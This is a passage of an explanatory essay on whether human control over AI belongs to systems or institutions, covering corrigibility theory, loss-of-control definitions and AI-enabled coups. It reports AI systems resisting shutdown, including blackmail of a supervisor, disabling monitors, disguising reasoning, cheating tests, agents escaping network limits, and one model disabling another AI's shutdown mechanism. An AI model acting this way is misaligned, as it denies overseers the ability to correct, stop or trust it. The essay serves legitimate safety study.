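# Is human control over advanced AI a property of systems or of institutions?

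## What does it mean to say that humans control AI?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to decide what AI systems do and to change that decision later. Some writers use the phrase to mean that somebody can give a single machine instructions and switch it off. Others mean that a society has a real say over which systems companies and states build, how fast they build them and what they use them for. An argument that is sound for the single machine can fail for the society, so it helps to separate the two meanings before asking whether either kind of control can exist without the other.

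OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, includes the commitment that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". Its detailed rules rank the sources from which an assistant may take instructions. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command, and it does not include humanity as a whole. Root rules come first. They come only from the Model Spec itself, and no message in a conversation can override them. System rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them between products. Next come developers, who build applications on OpenAI's models, and then users. Guidelines come last because even implicit cues from the context can override them. A web page or the output of a software tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some.

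That edition dates from 27 October 2025, and OpenAI revised the text in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new material on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what assistants can do, but no change to the ranking or to the sentence about humanity.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the gap. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everybody. This is a serious reason, but it also means that the commitment to humanity binds the company and is not an instruction to its models. Within the company, OpenAI's own staff approve each change to the rules. OpenAI gathers public views under the name "collective alignment" and has changed the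 text in response to feedback, but members of the public who comment on a rule have no power to change it.

So an assistant could follow the chain of command flawlessly, every day, without humanity being in control of anything.

### Two kinds of control

An AI system's *principal* is the person or body whose instructions and corrections it ought to follow. *System control* is one principal's ability to direct, correct and stop one AI system, including all its running copies. Software is easy to duplicate, and shutting down one copy does not stop the system if many others are still running.

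System control is easier when the machine has *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept, and not to obstruct, correction, retraining and shutdown by its principal. But system control describes what the principal can do, and a principal may have other means, such as a power switch that the machine cannot reach. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) made a related distinction between three human abilities: comprehension, which is understanding how a system works and what it will do; instruction, which is conveying to it what it should do; and control, which is the ability to keep hold of a situation, or regain it, when comprehension and instruction have failed. They conceded that pulling the plug is in a sense one more instruction, but one that can override all the rest. System control is broader than their "control" because it includes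 everyday instructions as well as the plug.

*Oversight* means watching what a system does and stepping in when needed, and either a single reviewer or a whole organisation can do it. A reviewer who watches closely but cannot step in effectively has little control over the system.

*Collective control* is the ability of a society, or of humanity, to set and change the *trajectory* of AI, meaning what people build, how fast, who builds it and for what use. Because this trajectory is not a single machine, it cannot be controlled with an off switch.

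### Who is in control, and at what level?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control broadly enough to cover both abilities, as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". Someone who hopes to win a lottery does not control it, because winning is possible but not reliable. Nobody controls the sunrise either, since the sun comes up whatever anyone does and the definition excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion. For the same reason, a society lacks collective control over AI if it happens to like where AI is going but could not have changed it.

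Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an entity and whatever achieves them a system. They define "system" broadly enough to include a thermostat and the Apollo programme with its 400,000 workers. To be in control, an entity must be able to set its goals and revise them as things change. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans, which writers on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, call requisite variety. Finally, the parts of its system must work toward roughly the same goals. A user who misreads what an AI assistant has done has a problem with sensing. A legislature that needs three years to regulate a product that changes every month has sensed the problem well enough but lacks the capacity to respond in time.

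On this account, a claim of control is incomplete until it states who is in control and at what level. In a delivery company, the driver controls the truck and the firm controls the route. In another example from Chin and colleagues, the sinking of the Titanic, the captain lost his ship and his life, while surviving passengers lost their belongings and could not keep to their timetable but still reached America. Similarly, in OpenAI's chain of command, a user has some control over a conversation, a developer over how a product behaves, and OpenAI over the limits on both. The claim that "humans control AI" specifies neither the person nor the level, so it cannot be tested until someone supplies them.

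Chin and colleagues' definition lets whoever sets a goal, along with the context, determine what counts as plausible and reliable. This is a weakness, because a government that once hoped to slow AI development but has since settled for writing labelling rules might count as fully in control, since it achieves everything it still attempts. The requirement that an entity be able to reset its goals partly guards against this. But an outsider would still have to determine whether the government lowered its aims freely or because it could no longer achieve the higher ones, which can be hard.

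The definition implies that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, which matters a good deal for collective control. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with AI-generated evidence that is easy to produce but hard to check. The judges can no longer do what they set out to do, even though no AI system has taken over the court or tried to.

### The people between the machine and the public

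An *institution* is a lasting arrangement of roles, rules and powers, such as a company, a court, a regulator, a market or a treaty. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of control on the fact that people in institutions decide whether to stop an AI system. It distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control requires technical control, because a decision to stop a machine has no effect if nobody is able to stop it. Technical control can exist without institutional control, however. A machine with a working off switch may run for years because no one is in a position to use it.

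Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate the point with a draft rule that Microsoft's AI division published in September 2026, which says that its models must never resist correction or shutdown. They think this is the right rule for the models, and ask who controls the shutdown switch and who decides to use it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' leading case took place between May and July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat those two months as a measure of institutional delay. That seems fair, but the case does not isolate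 institutional delay very well, because technical controls were failing too. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

Banking gives them a clearer illustration. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concern for years, but it never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. A bank does not rewrite its own logs to escape an order in the way a badly behaved agent might, so the weakness lay mostly with the people and their powers. (The regulator itself said afterwards that its toolkit needed strengthening.)

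*Institutional authority* is the power, information, independence and time these people have to decide whether to correct or stop a system. The term is safer than "institutional control", which could be confused with control by society at large. Institutional authority lies between system control and collective control and guarantees neither. For example, a safety officer who can halt a launch has plenty of institutional authority within one company but none over a competitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain in which each party relies on another to act for it but cannot fully see what the other is doing. Society relies on governments, governments on AI laboratories, boards on executives, and users on developers. OpenAI's chain of command covers only the lowest part of this chain.

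### One human or many, one system or many

How hard it is to control AI depends partly on how many people and AI systems are involved. Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI as delegation and classify cases by the number of each, counting the humans first. One person using one assistant is single/single delegation. A firm running many agents is single/multi. Several people who share one system, and may want different things from it, are multi/single. An economy in which many organisations each run many systems is multi/multi.

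When Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020, most technical work on AI safety concerned one human and one system. They understood the focus on this case, which is conceptually simpler and already hard, but argued that the situation would not stay that simple. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have good reason to reproduce what they see. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis. Events have confirmed it, since several companies now sell systems of similar ability and each serves many users.

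An optimist would expect people to coordinate by ordinary political means once the problem of controlling a single machine is solved. The best precedent for that hope is the ban on CFCs, industrial gases that thin the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the damage in 1973, and fourteen years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned production of the gases. Chin and colleagues cite the same episode as a working control loop on the scale of humanity, in which people sensed a danger, decided on a ban and carried it out. A pessimist would point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs belonging to competing firms interacted and caused a sudden fall in the stock market. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which precedent AI will follow and recommend preparing for the harder one. Their caution looks right, because AI is harder to regulate than CFCs in at least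 one way, which is that AI systems change while diplomats negotiate over them.

The scheme has two limits that bear on the difference between system control and collective control. First, it counts an institution as a single human when its members agree enough for an AI system to treat it as one, but Critch and Krueger leave open when that is so. OpenAI, for example, has many departments but looks like one principal from the assistant's side. Second, the scheme counts only those who delegate. It leaves out people who have never used an AI system but whose jobs or governments change because others do, and collective control has to include them.

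### Property or relation?

Control is a relation between an AI system and the institution that owns it if a change in either can end control. Suppose a careful owner sells a system, unchanged, to a careless one. If control were a property of the system alone, the sale would not affect it, and an engineer could certify a model as "under control" much as one certifies a brake. Now suppose the owner stays the same but replaces the system. An organisation with clear powers, good information and independent staff would control any system it bought if control were a property of the institution alone.

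The term "system control" already suggests a relation, since it means a principal's ability with respect to a machine. Rosenbacke and colleagues give reasons to treat it as one. The careless owner may have nobody with the authority to use the switch, and the careful owner may acquire a machine on which the switch does not work. But one side of a relation can matter more than the other. Nearly every failure may start in the machine, and any ordinary company might be able to control a well-designed system, in which case engineers would be right to concentrate on design. Or the failures may start mostly with people. Defining control as a relation does not settle which is true, because that is a question about causes.

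Unlike system control, collective control relates a society to a trajectory, with many owners and many machines in between. The easiest way to examine whether enough cases of system control add up to collective control is to imagine having one without the other.

### Four possible worlds

Each kind of control may be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are imaginary.

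| | Society can set and change the trajectory | Society cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Principals can direct, correct and stop their systems | Governments agree on a ceiling for the size of new AI systems. Developers keep to it, and when a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model, the model is gone that afternoon. | Every assistant obeys its owner and stops on command. Each company would prefer to go more slowly, and none does, because its rivals would overtake it. |
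| Principals cannot | Nobody can retrain or recall a certain kind of system once it is running. Legislators allow it for weather forecasting, keep it out of banks and weapons, and revise the list every year. | A system copies itself onto computers in many countries. Its makers cannot stop the copies, and governments cannot agree on a response. |

The world with system control but no collective control is the easiest to imagine. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that the pace of improvement was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the laboratories are in this position, where each company can slow its own work but not the others'. If so, a perfect off switch in every laboratory would not change the pace. The present fits this cell of the table only partly, because the incidents of 2026 show that system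 control is also incomplete. Both kinds of control come in degrees, and the table shows only the extreme cases.

Chin and colleagues allow for something close to the opposite mixture, in which people have collective control over systems that nobody can correct. They ask whether people can keep control of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, and do not require direct control over AI systems. A society might keep that kind of control by deciding where to rely on a system it cannot correct and where never to connect one. A sceptic will reply that anyone able to keep such a system out of the banks can probably also cut its power, and so has some control over the system itself. This objection is stronger for a weather-forecasting system in one building than for software already running in a million places.

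A ruler or a single company might also steer the trajectory of AI very effectively, with every machine obedient. By Chin and colleagues' definition, that ruler or company would be in control, but society would not. This case belongs in the upper right-hand cell of the table, along with the case of companies that cannot slow down, though it would feel very different to live in.

### What "loss of control" usually means

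Humans can lose system control or collective control, but official definitions of "loss of control" nearly always describe the loss of system control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces two particularly influential definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the phrase for cases where one or more general-purpose systems come to run "outside of anyone's control" and people have no clear way of regaining it.

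The word "anyone's" makes this standard easy to meet, because a system that obeys one company or one dictator is under someone's control. There would be no loss of control in this sense even if a few owners commanded every machine and the public commanded none.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, surveys the literature and finds no agreed definition of "loss of control". Writers differ on how capable a system must be before the term applies, whether the loss has to be permanent, and whether the thing lost is control or oversight. The definitions generally describe a situation in which people can no longer manage, direct or intervene in the operation of AI systems, so these disagreements are mostly about system control. For instance, a bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard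 Blumenthal lists seven ways in which a system might go wrong. Four of them measure its behaviour against what its designers or operators wanted, and the list mentions humanity only at the end, as the possible victim. Even the widest definition in the survey, from a policy proposal called the Gladstone Action Plan, is about a system escaping all human efforts to contain its impact. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope because of its uncertain nature. Chin and colleagues, reviewing much of the same literature, also conclude that "loss of control" commonly means losing control of the AI and seldom means losing control of what people ultimately care about.

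*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from publicly available information, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date". The study describes an older picture, in which a capable machine crosses a threshold and is suddenly beyond reach, and also *gradual disempowerment*, an idea from Kulveit and colleagues (2025). In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces their participation in them. This requires no coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power, and it could happen even if every system did what its owner asked.

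The narrow definitions are practical because laws need duties that somebody can perform. A developer can test whether a model shuts down when told to, and a regulator can ask to see the results, but no company can test whether humanity is directing AI's development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to identify and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and the European code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. A definition centred on the model works well enough for setting such duties. But compliance does not show that humans control AI, because a developer could meet every one of these duties in a year when nobody, the developer included, could change the speed or direction of the industry.

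## What makes one AI system correctable?

A developer who tests whether a model shuts down on command is testing system control, but a pass means little if the model had no way to refuse. Ordinary software always passes because an engineer can stop, edit and restart it, and the program has no way to interfere. Correction becomes a research problem once a system can plan ahead, act on other computers and work out how a shutdown would affect its task.

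### Why a machine might resist

If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it chooses whatever makes that most likely, it has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach, even if it has no fear of death and nobody programmed it to protect itself. If somebody switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem mathematically. Self-preservation here is an instrumental goal, useful for almost any other goal a system might have.

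The same reasoning covers changes of goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term, considers an agent that maximises a measure of success, U, when its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Explaining the mistake to the agent does not help, because it judges the correction by U, and a future spent pursuing U* scores badly by that measure. The agent could understand its programmers' intentions perfectly and still have an incentive to mislead them until they stop trying to fix it.

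In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this argument doesn't show that a system will resist shutdown, because self-preservation may help with one of its goals and conflict with others. A system that also gives weight to what people want has something to lose by defying them. Whether it resists depends on what its goals are and how much each one counts.

Thorstad brings the same objection against a theorem by Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. If its preferences meet certain rationality conditions and it expects a better outcome from staying on, it will reliably act to prevent the press. One condition is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk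 and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent may also prefer complying with requests to defying them, in which case Thornley's condition fails.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations that training never covered. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training, and under most of those goals the agent would have reason to avoid being shut down. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible for current models because they generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

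These objections weaken the claim that powerful systems are bound to resist correction. But they are less reassuring when a system's goals turn out to be wrong, because the error may be in how much weight it gives to human wishes.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible system. It must accept correction and shutdown, and preferably help with both. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also stay open to correction as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

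To make the problem precise, they reduce it to a single shutdown button. They then look for a utility function, meaning a numerical score that the agent tries to maximise, with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
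5. In every other respect it pursues its normal goal.

The fifth property excludes the easy answer, which is a machine that does nothing and is therefore perfectly safe to switch off.

Soares and colleagues reject penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button as a way to make it correctable. The agent would still gain by changing what its programmers believe, so the penalties would only push it to search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, instead of repairing the coil.

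### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues examine a more promising idea, adapted from Stuart Armstrong, which is to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the button was pressed, and then takes a second action a₂. One utility function, Uₙ, scores its normal work, and another, Uₛ, scores how well it shuts down.

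Simply switching from Uₙ to Uₛ when somebody presses the button does not work, because the agent compares the two. If shutting down scores too little, the agent will pay to prevent the press. If it scores too much, the agent will try to bring the press about, perhaps by behaving badly enough to frighten its programmers. So the proposal adds a correction, f, that makes the two cases equal:

- If the button stays up: U = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂)
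- If somebody presses it: U = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁)
- where f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here o is what the agent observes, and E[…] is its expected score given its first action. If the agent expects 100 points from normal work and 5 from shutting down, then f is 95. A press is then worth 5 + 95 = 100 points, the same as normal work, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing one. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

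The correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the same agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey the shutdown button takes some effort, and skipping that effort raises the value of normal work from 100 to 101. The machinery would then keep running after a press, so the expected shutdown score falls from 5 to −1,000. But f rises to 1,101 to compensate, which makes a press worth 101 as well. The agent therefore gains one point whether or not anyone presses the button. These figures are illustrative, but the proof covers any saving, however small, and any damage, however large, so the proposal fails the fourth requirement completely.

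The formula also gives the agent a reason to have its own button pressed after bad outcomes. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula values a press at the score the agent expects when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so building the arm is worth 10 points, as if heads were certain. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

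Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the building site, because the fault there lies in the balancing itself. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for a system in the middle of a job. Stopping machinery instantly may endanger people nearby, and dismantling the work safely may require part of the system to keep running for days.

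In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by contrast, Goldstein (2024) defends systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off, so its goal would serve as a tripwire. The drawback, which Soares and colleagues had identified, is that the system has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

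### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a positive reason for a robot to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. If the action goes ahead, the robot's score is the action's value to the human, which the robot is unsure of.

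Let the action be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The options then compare as follows:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Her veto is worth 4 points to the robot because it removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

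But people make mistakes. Suppose she stops a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. The expected value of deferring is then 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, which is higher than that of acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

That threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, acting at once would yield 9 and deferring would yield 9.5 − 10e, so deferring would be better only if the human erred less than 5 per cent of the time. In this example, the robot has a reason to defer only while she is less likely to be wrong than it is. That reason weakens as the robot gets better at predicting what she wants, and once it is certain, any chance that she will err gives it a reason to disable the switch.

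A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, she would wrongly allow an action worth −1 about 45 per cent of the time, but one worth −10 only about 12 per cent of the time. This makes deferring to her more attractive when the stakes are high. Some overseers are still too unreliable to be given an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

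In the model, therefore, the robot leaves its switch alone mainly because it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human of limited rationality, proving that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can add only so much uncertainty before the robot becomes of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

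The game assumes a single human whose interests the robot already aims to serve. Building a machine with that aim is an unsolved problem, and without it, uncertainty may not make a machine accept correction. Soares and colleagues had already described a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The human in the game is also the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

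Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the two players could represent the human race and all AI systems. But people disagree with one another, and the mathematics would carry over only if humanity had a single set of preferences and acted as one in controlling the switch.

### Two proposals from 2025

Two more recent proposals do not require a system that already aims at someone's good. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) would make corrigibility the system's only goal.

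One proposal gives the system a single ultimate aim, which is to empower a designated principal to understand, guide, modify and stop it. The proposal removes every other ultimate aim, including being ethical or helpful to the public. The system is still useful in ordinary ways because it follows instructions. If the principal tells it to be honest and helpful to customers, it does so because obeying is part of leaving the principal in charge. The usual instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, also come to serve the principal's control. The system has a reason to stay in working order only as the principal's tool, and an order to shut down overrides that reason at once.

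Finally, Potham and Harms hypothesize that a system that training left only roughly corrigible would have a reason to help its principal find and repair its remaining faults, so it might become more corrigible over time. They call this an attractor. If they are right, engineers would not have to get the goal exactly right on the first attempt.

Some of Potham and Harms's examples show how strict the idea is. In one, a principal orders the system to throw away all the food in the pantry, but it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. They class this as a failure because the system was pursuing something other than the principal's control.

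The paper is a research plan and reports no proof or experiment. Potham and Harms propose to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and check whether corrigibility persists as the models get larger. They would also give a model detailed instructions for dealing with third parties and test whether a later, conflicting order from the principal overrides them. Until somebody runs these tests, the attractor is a conjecture. An obvious alternative is that a system with a slightly wrong idea of what empowering its principal means might work hard to protect that idea. Potham and Harms also want technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal commands, which is hard to reconcile with having only one goal.

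The other construction, which Rubi Hudson first circulated in October 2025, leaves the original goal in place and changes how the system earns its reward. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, imagines an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. One square on the way may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. The agent ought to walk straight to the target and stop if asked. Penalising refusals only encourages a detour to the button, and rewarding shutdown encourages the agent to go looking for requests. The transformation avoids both problems as follows:

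1. Estimate the long-run value of each action under the original goal.
2. Pay the agent that estimate immediately, when it selects the action, and give it no stake in later rewards. It no longer has to survive in order to collect them.
3. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Since refusing is free, it has no reason to spend effort on blocking the request.
4. Pay the same amount whether it accepts or refuses, namely the estimated value of the action with refusal.
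5. Add a small bonus for accepting.

With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the result looks like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, then refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, then accept | 8 | 8.1 |

The best plan is to go straight there both before and after the transformation, but the machine refuses under the original goal and accepts after the transformation. The design is odd because the designer lets the machine refuse in order to make sure that it never does.

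Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, provided that the goal does not include its own survival as an end in itself. Until an update arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal, and no other corrigible goal does better. The agent also accepts an order to stop partway through an action. The proof about performance assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal motivates it. Blocking the channel for updates must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise nothing discourages the agent from blocking it.

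An extension addresses the requirement that utility indifference failed to meet. It penalises the agent for creating other agents that do not accept correction, so the designer needs to know in advance which actions create such agents. Hudson does not fully define these actions, but suggests counting the training of a neural network on an uncorrectable goal as a first approximation.

In a simulated grid like the one above, Hudson's agents faced shutdown signals from authorised and unauthorised channels. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the unauthorised signal, as intended, while agents trained in the other ways almost never did. In a fruit-picking simulation, the transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, but giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well.

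Hudson's result matters partly because other methods sacrifice more performance. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its life by resisting shutdown, but it also has no reason to do so when a longer life would be useful. In a game that lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, it picks between the two lengths at random, regardless of how many coins it could collect in the longer game. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting before anyone has shown that resistance to shutdown is a serious danger.

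### What current models do

Hudson's August 2026 revision of the paper also includes an experiment on language models. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo received programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Another model monitored their reasoning, and the prompt warned them that they would be shut down before submitting any code if the monitor caught them planning to cheat.

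When the prompt also told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent when it gave them the transformed version of the goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The transformed goal made the models more corrigible but did not reduce their cheating, which occurred at a rate of 92.2 per cent with that goal and 87.0 per cent without it.

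These are large effects, but Hudson changed only the prompt and did not train a language model on the transformed goal. A model that accepts shutdown because a prompt describes its goal in a certain way may behave differently under another prompt. Even 1 per cent is a lot for a system in wide use, since a million similar runs at that rate would produce ten thousand disabled monitors.

The best-known case of resistance comes from a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Thorstad recounts that in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

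The wording of prompts may account for some of the resistance seen in such tests. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team examined prompts that stress how important it is for the model to achieve its goal. The team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without such language, which hardly ever appears in the prompts businesses write. This suggests that much of the resistance comes from giving the assigned task too much weight, as the coffee robot does. Today's users can word their instructions more carefully, but that is less of a solution for systems that will set goals for other systems without a person checking the wording.

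The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid shutdown, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The panel's summary gives no rates, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" in the statement that the United Nations (2026) issued with the report on 1 July.

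The panel also warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. This makes good results harder to trust, because a model may accept shutdown in a test and resist it elsewhere. Bad results are also doubtful, because a model that recognises a contrived story may just be acting as the story suggests it should.

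Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But Thorstad disputes the inference that systems would resist even when their actions would cause a catastrophe and people have clearly asked them to stop. No experiment described here tests that situation. System control can fail long before a catastrophe, though, and for everyday purposes the evidence is discouraging. Developers can make resistance rare in a particular test, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will stay rare outside that test.

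### Who presses the button?

Even if all of this succeeded and a system accepted every correction that came through the proper channel, somebody would still have to decide who may use that channel. Hudson leaves this open, mentioning voluntary commitments, regulation and oversight bodies as possible answers. Hudson also notes that an update could turn a beneficial goal towards private interests. Potham and Harms ask for certified principals, audits, review boards for the riskiest uses, and laws that hold principals liable for what their systems do. A laboratory cannot supply any of these by training the model differently.

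The people in charge of the channel would also have to choose to use it. In the off-switch game, the human presses the switch whenever the action would harm her, and she gives up nothing but the action itself. A company whose most profitable model has started to misbehave has less incentive to withdraw it, because the company bears the cost while much of the harm may fall on strangers, who may not know that anything needs correcting. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Even when people decide promptly, a system that accepts every correction may do serious damage before anyone sends one.

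The requirements of Soares and colleagues cover any agents that a corrigible system builds, but not agents that somebody else builds, and they include nothing about another machine's off switch. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI system it had a history of friendly dealings with. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task, so Google DeepMind's explanation for self-preservation does not obviously apply.

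Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. They cannot withdraw those copies or see what people do with them, and users can retrain the copies to remove their safeguards. Even a company that can reliably shut down every model on its own servers cannot stop someone from running an altered copy of a competitor's model on a rented server.

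## Whom should a correctable system obey?

A corrigible system accepts correction from its principal, so it needs some way to tell its principal's corrections from everyone else's. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the prospect of an update through a designated channel never changes what the agent does. The mathematics includes whether an update came through such a channel, but not who sent it or why. By this definition, an agent that accepts updates from a thief who has taken over the channel is still perfectly corrigible. Hudson warns that the method could serve private interests and asks for rules on which channels count, who may use them and what changes those people may make.

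Control of a system always belongs to a particular person or group. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) point out in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that a faction, or the company that hosts a group of AI agents, can keep full control of them after the lawful authorities have lost it. Better corrigibility doesn't help the public then, because it makes the agents more dependable for whoever controls them.

### How a small group could use obedient machines

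In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought ask how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country. They start from the fact that rulers, even dictators, have always needed soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power more widely. Once AI systems can do this work, a ruler may no longer need people to do it.

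The most open route is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with systems that are personally loyal to that leader. The leader could defend each step as a way to save money or lives, and would not need hacking or deception.

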